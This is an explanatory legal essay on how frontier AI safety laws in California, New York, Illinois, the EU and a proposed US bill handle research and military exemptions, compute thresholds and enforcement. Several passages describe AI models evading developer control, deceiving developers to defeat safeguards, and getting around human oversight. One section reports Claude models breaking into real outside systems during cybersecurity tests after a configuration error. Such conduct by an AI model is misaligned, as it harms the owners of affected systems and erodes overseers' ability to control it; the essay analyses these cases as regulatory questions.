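# Research, military and open-weight exemptions in AI safety laws, and who may enforce those laws

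## What AI safety laws require and how they leave things out

AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models, with the aim of preventing very large-scale accidents and misuse. The existing laws are recent and fairly light. A developer must publish a document describing how it manages danger and tell the government when something goes wrong, but it does not need a licence to train or release a model. Each law also contains exemptions for activities, actors or products that its general wording would otherwise cover, and specifies who may take a violator to court. As of December 2026, four such laws have been enacted in the United States and Europe, and a fifth is before Congress.

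California was the first American state to pass an AI safety law. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and most of it has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It regulates "frontier developers", who are those that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases the model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow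 a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, guards its model against theft and decides on release. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from internal deployment, meaning the use of their own models inside the company.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The two states' laws still differ in how quickly developers must report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).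 Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's legislature had considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much broader, and only part of it concerns the most capable models. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed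 the duties for high-risk AI systems (in hiring, for example) to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The postponement does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

The fifth is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which remains a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AI bills have moved slowly through the House. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act would write California-style duties into federal law and add a yearly audit. The very largest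 developers would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it is aimed at.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, which explains why the American texts are alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state laws as a source for a possible federal one. A gap in California's wording therefore tends to reappear elsewhere.

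### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the American duties refer back to one term, "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 it has these elements, and a danger must meet all of them:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. (Storage is there because a thief could copy the model.)
- The model would "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
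- The harm is very large: either over 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or property losses exceed $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

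The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The last two elements of the list leave out some serious harms. If a model gave thousands of people medical advice, one at a time, and the advice killed some of them, no single incident would cause 50 deaths. On a plain reading, SB 53's definition also misses a $5 billion attack on a bank if a criminal used a model to help write the attack and supervised it at every step. The weapons clause does not mention cyberattacks, and the cyberattack clause requires an absence of human oversight. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons clause. It would also change the test for help with weapons from "expert-level" assistance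 to assistance "that is not publicly available".

### Four kinds of exemption

The exclusion for federal activity is one kind of exemption among several, and the kinds behave differently.

A scope exclusion exempts an activity or actor from the whole law. New York has one for accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and for Empire AI, a research computing consortium; California has no equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A definitional exclusion is part of a definition, as when SB 53 provides that catastrophic risk "does not include" a risk from publicly accessible information. A threshold is a minimum of computing power, revenue or spending below which a duty does not apply, such as the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model. Partial relief removes some duties but not others.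 The EU AI Act, for example, exempts many providers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) from its documentation duties but still requires them to publish a summary of their training data.

How a law leaves something out affects who has to prove what. Under the usual rule, which the US Supreme Court stated in *Federal Trade Commission v. Morton Salt* (1948), whoever claims the benefit of a special exception to a statute must show that it applies. A New York laboratory relying on the university exclusion would therefore probably have to show that its institution is accredited and that the work is academic research. With a threshold, the burden most likely falls on the state, because training a model with more than 10^26 operations is part of what makes a company a frontier developer. The state would have to prove this using records that the developer holds.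 A definitional exclusion is harder to place, since a court could read it either as part of the definition or as an exception to it. SB 53 settles the burden of proof only for whistleblowers' lawsuits, so for everything else these are inferences from general rules. The EU AI Act is more explicit. Its Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that bring the heavier duties, and Article 52 leaves it to the provider to argue that its model is an exception.

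The type of exemption also determines which duties a developer still has. A scope exclusion removes all of them, so a university that meets New York's test could train a model of any size and owe the state no report under the Act. A definitional exclusion removes one danger from the analysis but leaves the developer's other duties in place, so a company whose model only repeats textbook chemistry must still publish its transparency report. For thresholds, the remaining duties depend on which threshold applies. Under SB 53, a model below the computing threshold carries almost no duties. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so it cannot be used to enforce those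 duties against smaller ones.

### How the thresholds work

Thresholds exclude far more developers than any exemption that mentions research or defence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that SB 53 reaches about five to eight companies. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of 1,102 notable AI models going back to 1950, according to Our World in Data in December 2026. The highest estimate of training computation in it, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, less than ten times the American threshold of 10^26. About half of the models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

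The computing power used in training is simple to calculate if one knows the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, perform 10^19 useful operations a second. They reach 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A developer that stops on day 115 falls just short of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. Splitting the work into stages does not lower the total, because SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies.

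All the American laws set the threshold at 10^26. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also compares the EU threshold with a figure of 10^26 from American export policy. The EU's threshold is less rigid, because the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk and can amend it as technology changes.

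California and New York also apply a size test, which a developer meets if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The FRONTIER Act would instead consider both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending, while a very large one would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The EU has no such size test for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

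These formulas classify different companies as large. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model, spends $1 billion a year on development and earns $200 million a year from customers would be large under the federal bill but not in California or New York. A retailer with $100 billion in sales that spends $400 million on a single frontier model would be large in California and New York but not under the federal bill. A laboratory funded entirely by investors, with billions to spend and almost no revenue, would not be large under any of the three, because the federal bill requires both revenue and spending. This gap seems hard to justify on safety grounds, since a lack of customers doesn't make a model safer.

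According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's supporters responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the computing threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. New York's first version paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs, but New York later replaced this with California's formula.

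### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first good evidence of how well the computing threshold fits the models it was written for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that was reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The statutes also count reinforcement learning, so the company's figure is roughly comparable to the legal one.

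This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so one model above the compute threshold is enough to cover the company. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, read the statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. That they used this much is a guess, but a reasonable one given the word "most" in the statement.

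A company covered by SB 53 has to address only its frontier models in its transparency reports, safety framework and summaries of risk from internal use. It is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving smaller models. The main part of the Act also defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose one under that definition, no matter what it does. The part on whistleblowers uses the same definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee responsible for managing such risks can therefore report a danger from a smaller Claude model to the Attorney General with legal protection, although the company has no duty to publish anything about that model.

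A developer with no model above the threshold would have no obligations under the Act, even if its models matched the best of Anthropic's smaller ones.

McCandlish also argued that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs may miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident connected with the model-sharing site Hugging Face unregulated. His remarks appear in a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models.

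A fixed compute threshold becomes more lenient as training methods improve. If new methods let a developer do with one operation what used to take three, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations can match an older one trained with almost 3 × 10^26. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods have since improved about threefold. If so, a developer could now match it with about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

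Earlier writers worried more that fixed compute thresholds would cover too many models. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Because of this growth, Epoch AI warned that regulators with a fixed threshold would have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Larger training runs push more models over a threshold, while better methods make the models below it more capable, and a regulator may need to respond to either. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating compute thresholds as the technology evolves and complementing them with other measures.

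The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is odd, because the same subsection directs the regulator to target the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and greater efficiency is mostly a reason to lower the thresholds. Since the bill would also displace the state laws, Congress would have to amend it before anyone in the United States could apply those duties below the computing threshold of 10^26.

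California's process is slower but can either widen or narrow the law's coverage. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature then decides. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. At present they mostly cannot, because laboratories generally keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, and SB 53 does not require them to register or to disclose it. The FRONTIER Act would at least require large developers to register.

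David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the obvious fix, a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He said on 30 November 2026 that it would impose costs on smaller developers and so help the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He pointed out that leading models are at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher. The strength of this objection depends on how the law is drafted. If California simply replaced its current threshold with 10^25, small companies would have to produce transparency and incident reports, because those duties have no revenue test. If the lower threshold applied only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, the objection would be much weaker, but the threshold would still not cover a small company with a very capable model.

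### The five laws side by side

A duty also needs someone to enforce it. In public enforcement, a regulator or a government lawyer, such as an attorney general, does this. A law that gives private people the right to sue over violations of it creates a private right of action. Standing is the connection to a harm that a plaintiff must show before a court will hear the case. The five laws rely on public enforcement for their safety duties.

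| Law | Research | Military | Open weights | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No named exemption; the 10^26 threshold leaves out most academic models | Lawful federal activity is outside "catastrophic risk" | No separate rule | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | Scope exclusion for universities' academic research and Empire AI | Lawful federal activity is outside "catastrophic risk" | No separate rule | State Attorney General |
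| Illinois, SB 315 | The 10^26 threshold leaves out most academic models | Lawful federal activity is outside "catastrophic risk" | Same 10^26 threshold as for closed models | State Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Scope exclusion for AI developed solely for scientific research | Scope exclusion for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Partial relief, unless the model poses systemic risk | European Commission for general-purpose models |
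| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation is not "deployment" | Lawful federal activity is outside "catastrophic risk" | Releasing weights can count as a "substantial modification" | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |

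## Research exemptions in AI laws

New York's research exemption applies to specified institutions. The European Union exempts AI built only for scientific research, and separately exempts work on AI before it reaches the market or goes into use. California and Illinois have no exemption for universities, but they exclude some sharing of models from their definitions of "deploy". A project that is exempt from all duties in one jurisdiction can therefore be fully covered in another.

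### New York's exemption for universities

The New York exemption, in New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), is a single sentence with two parts. The first exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York from the RAISE Act "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. The second exempts the Empire AI consortium and its institute, regardless of what they do. Under New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), the consortium is a not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages the institute, a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo. The state is investing $275 million in Empire AI, according to Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium*. Six of the consortium's seven founding members are universities or university systems. The seventh,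 the Flatiron Institute, is a private research institute, so it probably cannot use the university exemption for work it does on its own.

The words "to the extent" mean a university can be exempt for one project and covered for another. If Cornell trained a frontier model to study how models learn and then sold access to it, the training would be exempt, but the sale would be hard to describe as academic research. The Act does not define "academic research", so a court would have to decide unclear cases, such as a university that opens its model to the public to study how people use it.

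The exemption probably matters only to private universities. The Act's duties fall on a "person" who trains a frontier model, and the list of persons in New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. On that reading, a public university isn't a "person" under the Act and needs no exemption. Illinois uses the same definition, so its law might not cover a frontier model trained at the University of Illinois but would cover one trained at Northwestern, a private university.

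A private university may also be large enough to face the heavier duties. Many large research universities, especially those with hospitals, take in more than $500 million a year. If tuition, grants and patients' fees count as revenue, such a university would become a "large" frontier developer as soon as it trained a frontier model.

### The EU's two exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if their developer built them and put them into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The same test applies to companies, universities and anyone else doing research. Under Recital 25, an explanatory paragraph that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints beside the article, any other AI system used in research stays subject to the Act, such as a commercial chatbot that a chemist uses to plan experiments.

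Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a provider places the AI on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies whatever the purpose of the work, so a company developing a commercial product is covered until it releases the product or starts to use it. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, as when a hospital tries an unfinished diagnostic tool on patients. The developer of a high-risk system must then either follow the Act's rules for such tests, which include writing a testing plan, or work inside a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that a public authority supervises.

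Scholars disagree about how much research these exemptions protect. Mantelero thinks the AI Act is "largely not applicable to research activities". Wernick and Meding (2025), who quote this view in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, think the Act applies far more often than AI researchers realise, because machine learning researchers normally upload their code and models when they publish a paper, and leading conferences encourage them to. Uploading a model to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face may count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. Article 2(6) mentions only putting AI into service, not placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying at release, so the upload may fall outside both exemptions.

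A small research group that published a tool for marking exams, for instance, might have built a high-risk system. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it and keep it secure for as long as it exists, and can be fined up to €15 million. Wernick and Meding point out that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to meet these duties. They want specific rules for publishing research, but not a very generous exemption, because companies could use one to avoid the Act.

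One reasonable reply to Wernick and Meding is that a provider makes AI available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", and a doctoral student who uploads one model with one paper doesn't seem to be engaged in commerce. The European Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Under the guide, non-profit organisations are judged case by case, taking into account how regularly they supply the product and what they intend. The student should be fairly safe under this test, but a university laboratory that regularly releases models with a corporate partner is in a weaker position. The risk is also less immediate than when Wernick and Meding wrote, because the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. However, the Act's prohibitions and its duties for general-purpose models already apply.

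### Sharing a model for research in California and Illinois

California's nearest equivalent to a research exemption is SB 53's narrow definition of "deploy" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is "developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York's definition is the same. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research to the excepted purposes, which are "researching, developing, or evaluating", but contains no exemption for universities.

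Deployment triggers the transparency report, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside testers before it has published anything. Any other arrangement would be hard to run, because a large developer's report must describe how involved outside evaluators were, and those evaluators need access to the model before the report is written.

The exclusion covers only research on the model itself. If a company gives fifty biologists early access so that they can design proteins, the primary purpose is biology, so the company has deployed the model. Illinois's extra word doesn't change this, because the research must still be on the frontier model, but the word may help an academic who wants to study how a model behaves without formally evaluating it. In all three states the developer must still report a critical safety incident, even if it happens while an outside tester has the model.

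### Are research exemptions justified?

The first argument for exempting research is usually that a model in a laboratory reaches only a few trained people, while a released one may reach millions, so a mistake in the laboratory should do less harm. This is true of most research models, but the argument is least convincing for the very capable models that the American laws cover. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model can do damage during testing. The amount of damage depends on what the model can connect to and how well its developer guards it, and universities are not obviously better at guarding models than companies are.

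Supporters also argue that research benefits people who never pay for it, so a law that discourages it harms society more than it harms the researcher. Recital 25 similarly refers to innovation and the freedom of science. But the value of research doesn't show that a particular duty would discourage it. California's basic transparency report must include details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A team that has just trained a frontier model could write this in an afternoon. Accident reports are also useful to other researchers. Companies do valuable research too, so this argument doesn't justify exempting only universities.

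Another argument for research exemptions is that small teams would struggle to comply with the laws. Wernick and Meding note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ran to about 50 pages of additional requirements. The argument is good in Europe, where a single student could trigger the duties for high-risk systems because those duties do not depend on computing power. It is weak in the United States, because small teams don't train frontier models. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on a fast chip, which is roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A university with that much money for computing could also afford staff to write the reports.

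The case for a research exemption is much stronger in the EU than in New York, where the computing threshold already leaves out almost every academic project. New York's exemption makes a difference only when a university works at the scale of a leading AI company, and at that scale the team is no longer small and the exposure may no longer be low. New York exempted universities from every duty, but it could have exempted them only from publishing documents and still required them to report accidents, which takes little effort and matters more for safety.

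*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) accepts that the European research exemption supports innovation but warns that people may misuse it. The obvious way to misuse it is to describe product development as science.

### Out-of-state universities and joint projects

New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Its research exemption applies to universities "in New York state". Suppose a private university in Massachusetts trains a frontier model purely for academic research, and colleagues in New York run a copy on their own computers. The model operates partly in New York, so the Massachusetts university appears to be subject to the bill. Columbia would be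 exempt if it had trained the same model for the same study.

It's hard to see a safety reason for this difference. The version the legislature passed in 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), exempted the academic research of accredited colleges and universities without restricting their location. The rewrite added the words "in New York state". A Massachusetts university with a campus in Manhattan might argue that it meets the new test. Any out-of-state university might also argue that the test violates the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may favour their own institutions. These arguments are untried because the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

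The Massachusetts university would not be exempt in California or Illinois either, but neither would universities in those states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. In the EU, a university in Boston has the same research exemption as one in Munich.

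When a New York university and a company train a frontier model together, the university's exemption does not extend to the company, which still has duties if it "has trained" the model. The Act's definition of a person also includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat the two partners as a single developer that is not a university.

The case is harder if the university does all the training and then hands over the finished model. Under the 2025 version, whoever received the full intellectual property rights in a model became its developer and took on the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* accordingly describes the exemption as covering academic research that the university does not later assign to someone else. The current definitions do not include this transfer rule.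 A company that received the model and adjusted it only slightly could argue that it never used 10^26 operations itself, while the university could argue that its own work was academic research. The state's best answer would be that training a model for a company to sell is not academic research. This would probably succeed if a contract had promised the model to the company from the start. The state's case would be much weaker if the company became involved a year after the research ended.

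Under the EU Act, a joint project loses the Article 2(6) exemption once either partner also plans a product, because science is then no longer the project's sole purpose. Wernick and Meding observe that researchers can rarely foresee when this will happen. Losing the exemption may not matter much during training, since Article 2(8) protects both partners until they release the model or put it to use.

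### A company's own research assistant

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. One important internal use is AI research, in which a model writes code, runs experiments and helps build its successor. Is an unreleased model exempt as research if a company uses it this way?

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment, though the question remains open. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The simplest argument for coverage is that the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union", which a company does when it gives its staff in Paris an internal research assistant. The Act also covers organisations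 in the Union that use an AI system under their own authority, and foreign companies if people in the Union use the system's output. So a company might be covered even if it ran the assistant only in California, provided its European staff used the results.

The argument against coverage depends on a distinction between systems and models. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds the software that lets people use it. The Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Its definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

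Pistillo's main reply relies on another sentence in Recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A research assistant needs access to files, computers and other tools, so in practice it will nearly always be a system. Commission guidelines also give use in internal processes as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. A company could still rely on the exception for inessential internal processes. That seems hard to defend for an assistant that does much of the work on the company's next commercial model, but easier for one that summarises papers.

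If the Act does cover internal use, the company's remaining defence is that it built the assistant solely for scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo answers that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and that only scientific research has this exemption. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which separates the two by scale and purpose. By that test, small, controlled studies are scientific research, such as training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Work that improves a company's training methods or gets more out of its chips is product-oriented. An assistant that helps to build a more capable model for sale would then fall outside the exemption.

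A company could object that this defines science too narrowly, since EU data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Pistillo concedes that scale is also a doubtful guide, because some pure science is enormous. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is just as hard to apply, because an assistant might discover a new machine learning method that is a scientific result this year and part of a product the next.

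Most real cases can be decided without defining science. A company that intends to sell a model, or whose lawyers and salespeople use it alongside the researchers, did not build it for the sole purpose of scientific research. The definition matters mainly for a model that a company builds only to do AI research and never sells, which could well be its most capable model. For models that reach the market, Article 55 requires the provider to deal with systemic risks over the model's whole life, including the period before release. If the Article 2(6) defence succeeded, a company would have fewer duties for a powerful model it kept permanently to itself than for one it eventually sold.

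The American state laws avoid most of this dispute because they mention internal use and make no exception for research by companies. Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a frontier model "extensively internally", and how it handles the risk that the model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The New York bill is slightly stricter because the state office that receives the summaries must agree to a different schedule. Illinois also requires summaries, but its framework requirement does not begin until 2028.

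A company that used a frontier model as its research assistant would therefore have to tell these states something about the danger, but it would not have to tell the public much. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a transparency report, and the summaries are exempt from public records laws. The states ask only for summaries of assessments the company has made, so the company's own framework largely determines how much they learn. Smaller developers don't have to send summaries.

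### A safety test that reaches real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testing a model for dangerous abilities is among the most useful kinds of safety research, and a research exemption should protect it. But the incidents show why an exemption shouldn't rely on the premise that research exposes few outsiders to risk, since one setup mistake allowed tests that were supposed to affect nobody outside to reach real systems.

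If a model broke into a company's network while following its test instructions, but hurt nobody and concealed nothing, a New York university doing academic research would have no duty under the RAISE Act to report it. A company would have no exemption, but it might not have to report the break-in either. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable critical safety incident in the same way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only at the scale of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. Deception counts only if a model uses it against its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in does not seem to meet any of these conditions.

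The deception clause contains a small research exemption for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible because a laboratory would otherwise have to report every test that elicited deception. The exemption would not cover a model that deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking.

New York's 2025 version would have been more likely to cover the accident. Its list of safety incidents included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Neither required an injury, but the event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A test environment accidentally connected to the internet could plausibly qualify as a failure of technical controls. In this case, the rewrite's narrower definition of an incident excludes more than the university exemption does.

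Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing only before a model is on the market, and it does not cover testing "in real world conditions". If an unreleased model accidentally acts on real systems during a simulated test, one reading is that the exemption ends at that point. Another is that it continues, because the developer was still running a simulated test, although badly. The second reading fits the wording somewhat better, because the definition of real-world testing concerns testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the model to attack strangers. However, it would preserve the exemption after the reason for it has disappeared. A legislature could avoid this by exempting a test only while it stays inside systems whose owners have agreed to it, and by requiring a report as soon as it reaches anyone else's.

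## Military and national security exemptions in AI laws

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act have a narrower exemption. They exclude the federal government's lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk, but a company that supplies the military still has its other duties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, appears to have no military exemption, although it might not bind the military.

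### What the EU leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who builds or uses them. A private company that builds targeting software for an army is as exempt as the army's own programmers. But an army gets no exemption for AI with a civilian purpose, so a military hospital that used AI to diagnose soldiers' children would probably have to follow the Act. The exclusion also covers systems that run outside the EU and send their results to European armies or intelligence services, provided the results serve no other purpose in the EU.

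Many systems have several purposes or acquire new ones, and the AI Act's *Recital 24* explains how the exclusion applies to them.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system only for an army | No | Nobody |
| The army lends that system to the police | Yes, to the police's use | The police |
| A company sells one system to armies and civilians | Yes, but not to the army's use | The company |
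| An army adopts a civilian system | Not to the army's use | Nobody, for that use |

If an army lends the police its facial recognition system for a weekend to look for suspects in a crowd, the Act applies for that weekend because temporary uses count. This includes its limits on live facial recognition in public places. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, the police will also have to ensure the system meets them, even though the army's supplier had no reason to keep the necessary documents. Article 46 eases this requirement slightly by letting an authority temporarily approve a system before the usual checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life.

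The military exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both systems and models. On a literal reading, a company that offered a general-purpose model in the EU only to armies would still have to document the model and, if it was capable enough, reduce its systemic risks. The company could reply that Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, and that regulating a model amounts to regulating the weapons that contain it. The wording slightly favours applying the duties, but the Commission seems unlikely to choose an army's supplier for its first test case.

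### Is the exclusion wider than EU case law allows?

The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide which activities this puts outside EU law. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned national laws that required telecoms companies to keep data about their customers' communications for the security services. The Court held that EU privacy law applied because the state had placed duties on private companies, and that it would not apply to measures a government carried out entirely by itself.

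Article 2(3) treats private companies the opposite way. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption therefore goes beyond what the case law allows. She says the case law should prevail because it forms part of the EU's primary law and so ranks above legislation. In 2021, member states tried to put almost the same wording as Article 2(3) into a proposed privacy regulation.

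*La Quadrature du Net* does not seem to make the AI Act's national security exclusion invalid. In that case, governments tried to escape an EU law that already covered the companies involved. In the AI Act, the legislature itself chose the exclusion, and the EU does not have to regulate everything it has the power to regulate. The case law is more useful for interpreting the exclusion. The Court reads security exceptions strictly and the Act does not define national security, so a judge who disliked the exclusion could narrow it without striking it down.

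The EU AI Act excludes national security but covers public security, and EU law defines the two in much the same terms. Both concern serious threats to the state's institutions and society's fundamental interests, so judges have plenty of room for interpretation. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. This test is hard to apply to software. A company that sells a border agency a system for spotting terrorists among travellers can't know at the time of sale which kind of threat the agency will use it against. Civil society groups worry that governments will simply call such uses national security.

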